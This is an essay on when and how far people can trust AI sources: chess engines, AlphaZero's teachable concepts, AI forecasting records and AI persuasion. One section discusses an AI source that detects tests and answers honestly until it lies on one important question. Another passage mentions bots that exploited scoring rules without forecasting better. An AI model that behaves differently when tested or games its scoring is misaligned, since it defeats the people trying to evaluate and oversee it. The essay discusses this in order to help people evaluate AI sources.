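*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained only on games against itself, instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers can describe the idea only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers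 that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies.

Some endgames are even harder to explain. Programmers have built tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, by starting from all possible checkmates and working backwards. In 1991 Lewis Stiller used this method to find a win with rook and knight against two knights that takes 243 moves to reach a simpler winning endgame. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Unlike an engine's estimate, the table's result is certain if the program that built it was correct.

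### Replacing one's own judgment

A player who disagrees with an engine has to decide whether to give her own opinion any weight. *Preemption* is the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, traces this view to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work inspired Linda Zagzebski's theory of authority over belief. Raz, who was concerned with practical authorities such as governments, argued that someone should obey an authority if obeying would make her more likely to do what she has reason to do than deciding for herself would.

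The main argument for preemption in matters of belief is that if an adviser is more reliable than the judge, any compromise between their opinions will make the judge less accurate than adopting the adviser's opinion would. Nick Bostrom has proposed a similar principle for superintelligent advisers.

A simple example shows how far the argument works. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, the judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they can expect:

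| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 665 | 35 |
| Judge wrong | 285 | 15 |

The judge and the adviser disagree on 320 questions, and the judge is right on 35 of them, or about 11%. If she always follows the adviser, she gets 950 right. If she keeps her own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones she is right about, she gets 900.

A judge who weighed the two opinions correctly would reach the same answers as she would by preemption, because the adviser's opinion would always outweigh hers. The adviser's odds of being right on any question are 19 to 1, and hers are 7 to 3. In practice, preemption may do better, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people give their own opinions too much weight when they receive advice.

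But preemption wastes some information, because the judge's own opinion should affect how sure she is even though it should not change her answer. When she and the adviser agree, the answer is right 98% of the time, and when they disagree, the adviser is right only 89% of the time. A judge who ignored her own opinion would be 95% confident in both cases. A judge who needs at least 93% confidence to act should act when they agree and investigate further when they don't.

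### When the adviser's record is a poor guide

The figure of 11% depends on the errors being independent. People often share errors with their advisers, for example because they learned from the same books. The opposite can happen too, if the judge happens to be good at exactly the questions the adviser gets wrong. The extreme cases look like this:

| Errors | Judge right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree |
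|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 98% |
| The judge shares all the adviser's errors | 0% | 93% |
| The judge shares none of them | 14% | 100% |

So the judge should follow the adviser when they disagree, no matter how their errors are related, as long as the 95% and 70% figures are right for the questions at hand. Shared errors mainly make agreement less reassuring. A second adviser's agreement also counts for less if they would probably repeat the first adviser's mistakes, as with Mochizuki's supporters. Stockfish's developers have trained its neural network partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

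The adviser's 95% accuracy may not hold for a particular kind of question. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a neural network that plays standard chess at a rating of 2750 without searching ahead. The network falls to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back row. If an adviser's accuracy dropped to 60% on such questions and the judge's stayed at 70%, the judge would be right in 61% of their disagreements. Stockfish is extremely strong at Chess960, so a judge cannot assume that all engines have the same limits.

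Even within its usual range, a program can have a weakness that its average results conceal. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program for the board game Go by exploiting one. Researchers had discovered it by training another program to look for weaknesses. The Go program misjudged the safety of its own stones when they formed a ring, a danger that human players spot easily. Ordinary games had not revealed the problem because opponents rarely played that way.

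The judge may also have information that the adviser lacks. An engine looks for the best move against perfect play, but a player may know that her opponent is tired or short of time, or that she needs a win to stay in a tournament. She may then be right to choose a riskier move, even if the engine's move would be best against a perfect opponent.

Overruling an adviser on the same question is riskier. Suppose that on 100 of the 1,000 questions the judge has special information and is right 99% of the time. If she overrules the adviser on those questions, she can expect to correct about five mistakes and introduce one, so she gains four correct answers. If she only imagines that she has special information, and is right 70% of the time, she loses 25. To come out ahead, she would have to be right more than six times out of seven when she thinks she has special information.

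### Lange's alternative to preemption

Most philosophers who reject preemption hold a *total evidence* view, on which an authority's opinion is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) defends a version of this view for AI systems and argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system than when it is a person.

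One objection to preemption is that even an excellent authority can overlook something the layperson knows. People who use a very accurate AI system may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Another objection is that preemption can keep people trusting the wrong authority, because it requires them to set aside the doubts that might change their minds. Human authorities sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and Lange thinks AI systems offer fewer such signs. A third objection is that users give up their own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis from an AI system no longer has any medical grounds for it.

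Lange's own rule is that users should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the range in which people have tested the system.
- There are signs of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they should defer. This makes the rule look more like preemption with exceptions than like weighing all the evidence. Defenders of preemption also let people stop deferring once they learn that a source is unreliable, so they could accept the first two conditions and probably the third. The main disagreement is about the fourth, which allows the user's own reasons about the subject to count again.

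Lange is right that such reasons sometimes matter, but the condition is too easy to satisfy. Almost anyone who disagrees with an engine can think of something it might have missed, and a strong engine has usually considered it. The judge in the example above stands to lose much more than she could gain, so she should require good evidence that the system lacked the information, not just that it might have. In chess, the user's knowledge about her opponent clearly meets this standard, but a feeling that the engine has underestimated her attack does not.

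Lange also worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill to notice when an AI system fails. Chess players are partly protected from this because they may not use engines during tournament games and must find moves alone. Doctors have no such rule, so a hospital might have good reason to make them diagnose some patients on their own before consulting an AI system, even if this did not improve those diagnoses.

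### Authority without expertise

According to Lange, Rico Hauswald defines epistemic authority by function, as being in a better position than someone else to provide reliable knowledge. Some AI systems are in that position, so an authority under this definition need not be a person. Goldman, by contrast, requires an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate its reasons. If a chess engine has no beliefs, it would not meet Goldman's definition, however well it plays.

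*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so high accuracy alone does not make them experts or oblige people to rely on them. But a person who uses such a system well can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

Endgame tables are a problem for this argument. A table is a stored list of results and presumably understands nothing, but a player who disagreed with it about who was winning would be foolish not to defer to it. Whether to follow a source's answer therefore cannot depend on whether the source understands it. The hybrid is also not always more reliable than the machine. In the example, the judge who is right 70% of the time adds nothing to the adviser's accuracy, although comparing their answers helps her see which ones are less certain.

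Understanding might still matter in other ways, because a source that understood its subject might recognise an unfamiliar kind of question and say so, and might be able to explain its answer. A table that can only be consulted and a teacher whose pupils eventually manage without her can both be called authorities, but the difference matters to someone who wants to learn.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

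Schut and colleagues tried to use AlphaZero to teach chess. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task, and they searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts without deciding beforehand what they might be.

The network represents each position as long lists of numbers, one list for each of its layers. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. Write z⁺ for the network's numbers at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ for its numbers at the same step of the worse one. In simplified form, they looked for a list of weights v that makes

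|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

as small as possible, while v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping the weights small forces most of them to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a good plan avoids. The researchers also compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off later, to reduce the chance of picking up noise.

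They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas the program had learned late in its training.

The researchers kept only the concepts that could be taught, which removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. To test each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

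A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in its response to grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this filter is evidence that a concept is rare in human play, but it doesn't show that no human has ever thought of it.

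The researchers then tested four grandmasters, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the earlier version of the study, name as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published scores are anonymous:

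| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts involves an early bishop move. A grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks from g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks pointless. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have a good position, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn advance. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

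The result is impressive because these players had so little left to learn, but the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If the 13 concepts are treated as separate observations, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be much less certain, though still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

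The study also had no control group of grandmasters. Puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves after seeing several of AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. They could have answered it better by showing some grandmasters solutions based on one concept and testing them on another. They made a similar comparison for the student program, but not for the grandmasters.

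### Putting the ideas into words

The grandmasters learned from examples, and it is unclear how much of AlphaZero's knowledge anyone could put into words. Lomasov and colleagues could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of their chess network. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. But the grandmasters' improvement suggests that a pupil can learn a skill before anyone has named it, as chess pupils often do.

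Language models can explain an engine's move fluently, but their explanations are often poor. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested eight models on 100 positions from master games. They showed each model positions that followed from Stockfish's best move and positions that followed from a weaker one, and asked for general ideas that distinguished the two groups. They then tested those ideas on new positions, including near misses, in which a player started with the best move but later lost the advantage.

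Many ideas failed on the near misses. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original groups perfectly but had little to do with why White was better. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when it proposed ideas for each position. Press and Golubev then had the models build a collection of general ideas, keeping only those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Choosing explanations from this collection raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of any model.

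Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred the new method in about 60% of 232 choices, but the margin of error just includes 50%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. So even good players would have had trouble identifying the better explanation by reading it. This is a reason to also test explanations on new positions.

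An explanation might be useful without being the engine's own reason for the move. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. This may not matter to a player who wants to improve, but it matters to someone using the explanation to decide whether to trust the engine.

### Learning from machines in Go

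The best evidence of learning outside the laboratory comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and its team had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players have improved since the match by departing from traditional strategies.

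*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. When this dependence is strong, a move in one place can change the situation elsewhere. It rose most sharply between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high, which brings professional play closer to that of engines. But the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, when Go programs were improving but still weaker than professionals. The study cannot show how much of the change AI caused, or whether players understand the engines' ideas or mainly copy their moves.

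People have learned much less from some other successful systems. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) contrasts AlphaGo with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from them about how proteins fold. If both programs disappeared, people would keep what they had learned from AlphaGo but could not make AlphaFold's predictions themselves.

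### Whether teaching shows that a claim is true

AlphaFold and the endgame tables show that a source can be right without being able to teach. A source can also successfully teach a rule that is wrong. For generations, Go teachers taught their pupils that invading a corner at the start of the game was usually a mistake, and pupils learned to apply the rule correctly to new positions. Then AlphaGo's successors began to invade corners early and win, and professionals soon did the same.

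Schut and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because it counted an answer as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. If AlphaZero had been systematically wrong about some type of position, a grandmaster could have learned its mistake and scored better. The improvement shows that there was a consistent pattern to learn, and AlphaZero's wins are the reason to think that pattern is good chess.

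Teaching can still lead to better evidence. A pupil who has learned an idea can look for exceptions, combine it with what she already knows, and try it against opponents the teacher has never met. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether someone has learned a machine's concept by asking her to predict how the machine would classify new examples, which is close to what the grandmasters did, or by seeing whether she improves at the task itself, for instance whether her chess rating rises. Only the second method also tests whether the concept is sound. If players who had studied AlphaZero's concepts began to win more games than equally strong players who had spent the same time on other training, that would be evidence for the concepts that did not depend on AlphaZero's evaluation of its own moves.

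## AI forecasts: trust based on a record of results

Someone who knows no astronomy cannot check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. Goldman uses an eclipse prediction as his example of a statement that only experts can assess at first but anyone can assess later. As with a chess game, she can tell from the result who was right, but not why.

Most forecasts are harder to score, because they are probabilities. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, she may have misjudged the election, or the loss may be among the 30% of cases she allowed for. The judge needs many forecasts to tell the difference.

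### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen as often as she says they will. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain.

Calibration alone is not enough reason to trust a forecaster. In a spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the answer to 33% of the yes-or-no questions was yes. Someone who gave every question a 33% chance of yes would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the questions.

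The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each question, one takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Penalty |
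|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 0.9 | It rained | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The mayor wins re-election | 0.7 | She lost | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| A rail strike this month | 0.2 | No strike | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The penalties add up to 0.54, so the Brier score is 0.18. Answering "50%" every time scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, and answering "33%" every time would have scored about 0.22 in the spring tournament.

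Exaggerating does not help. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can only change the second part, which is zero when she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.21, but if she says 100% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.30.

A forecaster's score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Alexander (2026) makes this point about hit rates in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and it also applies to Brier scores. A Brier score of 0.05 would be poor for predicting whether the sun will rise and astonishingly good for predicting coin flips. The fairest way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions at the same time.

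### How good AI forecasters are

In July 2025, AI models were still clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested them on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores were better than the human crowd's but significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. In summer 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth out of 549, the first AI in the top ten (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). A year later, an AI won for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

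Winning the Cup is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ben Wilson, who compares people and AI systems for Metaculus, pointed out in 2025 that the contest had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs, some of whom answered just a handful. The contest also gives points for answering more questions, which favors a program that can answer them all. Luck matters too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes the leaderboard for 20 August 2026, which has people in second and third place, so at least one AI system must have overtaken both before the end.

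Metaculus runs a better comparison in its FutureEval series, which is mainly a tournament for bots, AI programs that submit forecasts automatically. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on its site, answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

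Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. It chose the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. If it had chosen the ten that did best on the shared questions, it would have favored bots that were lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

The bots' score on each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

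where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
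| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 69.8%. So the bots almost closed a large gap in about a year. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time.

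Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the top ten, presumably because the weaker bots pulled the combined forecast away from the better bots' forecasts.

Another benchmark supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, which the Metaculus comparison did not require.

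### How long a record must be

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the judge wants to know which is better. She subtracts one forecaster's penalty from the other's on each question and averages the differences. If the differences typically vary by σ per question, luck moves the average of n questions by about σ/√n, its standard error. A common rule is to treat a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors from zero. To detect a difference of δ, she therefore needs about

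n = (2σ/δ)²

If the forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, she needs (2 × 0.1/0.01)² = 400 questions for about an even chance of detecting the difference, because luck will push the observed average below 0.01 half the time. For an 80% chance she needs nearly 800. Halving the average difference quadruples the number of questions needed in both cases.

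The uncertainty that Metaculus reports for the spring implies that scores varied by about 18 points per question. With that much variation, confirming the spring gap of 1.25 points would take about 840 shared questions, and confirming the summer gap of 0.26 would take about 19,000. Metaculus holds three tournaments a year, so at 99 shared questions each, reaching 19,000 would take more than 60 years. Fewer than 20 questions would have been enough to detect the 20-point gap of 2025, even though scores varied more then.

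Most people judging a forecast need to know whether the bots might be much worse than the professionals, not who is ahead by 0.26 points. The summer results limit how much worse the bots might be. Wilson's figures imply a 95% range from about 6.5 points behind the professionals to about 6 points ahead. At the bottom of that range, the bots would give about 66% to something the professionals gave 70%.

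Real records are less informative than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, questions often depend on each other. Someone who answers fifty questions about one election may get most of them right or wrong for the same reason, so they count as far fewer than fifty separate tests. Second, AI systems change. Metaculus lets bot makers update their programs during a tournament, and by the time a model has answered 800 questions and the outcomes are known, its maker may have replaced it. The judge then has a record for a company or a method, which is still useful but is weaker evidence about the current program.

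### Selective reporting

In an old swindle, someone sends 1,024 people a prediction about a share price, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and would reasonably be impressed.

This can also happen without dishonesty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. For some questions, ForecastBench shows them the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. If all 527 were as good as that price, a test with a 5% rate of false alarms would still identify about 26 of them as better. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten the price and 442 had scored worse. A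 program that just copied the price would have ranked near the top, but its forecasts would have given no new information to a judge who could already see the price.

Trading profits can test whether a forecaster's predictions improve on the market price. A start-up founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every bet were fair, any betting strategy would have had at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless a huge number of people tried. But the founder chose what to tell him, so someone judging the claim would want to see every trade on every account, and to know whether the profit came from good forecasts or from reacting to news a few seconds before other traders.

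A source can also improve its average by choosing which questions to answer. Two bots in the spring tournament had averages good enough for the top five but had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score partly for this reason. It also had to change some questions about counts, such as aircraft deliveries, because some bot makers had found that they could score better by putting all their probability on whole numbers. This worked because of the way the site handled such questions, and it did not make the forecasts any more accurate.

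Testing an AI model on past events is quick, but the answers may be in its training data or turn up in a web search. Hardy had the same difficulty with theorems that Ramanujan might have read. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus is wary of claims that AI has caught up with people when those claims rest on questions that had already been settled. Forecasts that the source registers before the event, and cannot later withdraw, avoid both this problem and the swindler's trick.

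### New kinds of question

Even a long and honest record may not carry over to a new subject. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated its progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

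Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September. AI researchers also made some very poor forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis until about 2054.

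An earlier tournament showed the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, which a judge could not have seen from the overall scores alone.

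Todd's examples are fewer independent tests than they appear to be, because most of them depend on how fast AI improved in one period. Someone who misjudged that speed would get all of those wrong. The timing of his review also made underestimates easier to find than overestimates. By October, a forecast for December may already have been exceeded, but it is usually too early to say that it was too high. Todd had predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and says this may prove too optimistic. Still, neither point can account for a gap as wide as the one between 32% and 94%, and the 2022 forecasts went wrong in the same direction.

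The company leaders' success at forecasting AI progress is not a good reason to trust them on other subjects, because they have an interest in predicting fast progress and progress happened to be fast. But a source with a steady bias can still be useful if readers correct for it. Todd suggests that someone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

AI forecasters have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that earlier in the summer the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. An event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, so this miss would mean little by itself, but it means more as one of a long series of misses in the same direction.

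Alexander also asks whether AI systems can forecast what will happen under some condition. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. People who want advice usually need to know what an action would cause, which is even harder to forecast. Suppose a central bank tends to cut interest rates when a recession is coming. A forecaster could correctly predict higher unemployment if the bank cuts rates, even if the cut would reduce unemployment. An ordinary record can't show whether a forecaster understands the cut's effect, because the judge never sees what would have happened without it. Researchers at the institute are trying to test forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from the same point after changing one decision.

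Good average results can hide failures on important subjects too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in a study of about a million forecasting questions, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Anyone who wants to use a source on a new subject should therefore first test it on a few dozen questions from that subject. This will not reveal small weaknesses, but it should reveal one as large as the bots' 20-point deficit in 2025.

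### Questions with distant answers

That advice does not help with a forecast for 2050. Most records cover forecasts only a few weeks or months ahead, because those can already be checked. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this complaint about ForecastBench. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells human forecasts and so has an interest in finding fault, but the complaint is fair.

A judge should score long-range forecasts only after their deadlines have passed, even if some questions are answered earlier. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, and each event has a 30% chance. One forecaster says 30% every time, and the other says 90%. After three years, ten of the events have happened, and the other 90 could still happen in the remaining seven years. If the judge scores only the ten answered questions, the first forecaster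 has a Brier score of 0.49 and the second has 0.01, where lower is better. After ten years, when 30 events have happened and 70 have not, the first has a score of 0.21 and the second has 0.57.

She can also ask for shorter-term forecasts. A source that expects a disease to disappear by 2050 should be able to say roughly how many cases there will be in 2028. If that estimate turns out badly wrong, she has an early reason to doubt the 2050 forecast. She learns less if it is right, since many different views about 2050 could imply the same number for 2028.

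### A source that behaves differently when it matters

Judging a source by its record assumes that it will treat the next question as it treated the earlier ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced the pollution while it lasted. More tests of the same kind would have improved the cars' record without revealing that some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

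A forecaster who answers ordinary questions honestly but plans to lie about one important question will have the same record as an honest forecaster until that question comes up. The likelihood ratio between the two stays at 1, however many correct forecasts she makes before then.

AI models can often detect when they are being tested. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots even describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. There is no sign that this changed how any bot behaved in these tournaments, but they were not designed to detect such a change.

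A judge can reduce the risk by making tests and real uses hard to tell apart. She might mix the question she cares about with many others, ask it in several forms, or put it to AI models from different companies without revealing what depends on the answer. This works well for a question about next month's oil price, but badly for obviously important questions, such as whether to launch a military attack, and for plans with no comparable record.

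### Whether the source's own confidence helps

A source that said when it did not know would save the judge much of this work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often AI models do so on factual questions. It counts the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The first two columns below come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last two show what this would mean if each model knew the answers to 60% of the questions and always gave them:

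| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Likelihood ratio of an answer | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 1.7 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 2 | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 9 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 25 | 97% |

If Gemini 4 Argon gave an answer, that would be strong evidence that the answer was correct, while an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra would be weak evidence. Argon is not necessarily the better model overall, because models differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, and one that declines too readily will withhold some correct answers.

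A forecasting source states its confidence as a probability, which the judge can check against its record. If events that the source gives a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time, she can read its "90%" as 75%. She does not need to know why it is overconfident, as long as it is overconfident to about the same degree each time. Until she has enough results to check, a stated 90% shows only how sure the source sounds, and GPT-6.2 Astra's guesses show that this can be a poor guide to how often it is right.

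## AI persuasion and debate: how much it counts to be convinced

Most sources give arguments for their claims, and people usually treat finding an argument convincing as a reason to believe its conclusion. This is a poor reason when the source is much better at arguing than the judge is at finding flaws. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that a public assembly would choose him over a doctor for a medical post if the two competed for it.

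### What conviction is worth

Suppose a source argues for a claim and the judge finds the argument convincing. How far that should move her depends on how often the source would have convinced her if the claim were false. Here are three invented sources, each arguing for a claim that the judge initially gave a 20% chance:

| Source | Convinces her if the claim is true | Convinces her if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability if convinced | Probability if not |
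|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advocate | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| Skilled advocate | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Superb advocate | 99% | 99% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Better advocates convince her more often, but being convinced by them is weaker evidence that a claim is true. If a source can argue equally well for true and false claims, being convinced is no evidence either way. But if the skilled advocate fails to convince her, that is good evidence against the claim, because he fails four times as often when he is wrong as when he is right.

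A source's decision to argue for a claim can also be evidence, regardless of how good the argument is. A scientist who argues only for what she believes is also telling the judge her opinion. But a lawyer argues for the client, and an AI system may argue for whatever its instructions say, so it matters who chose the conclusion.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading. The persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question.

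| Persuader | People who chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | People who chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |

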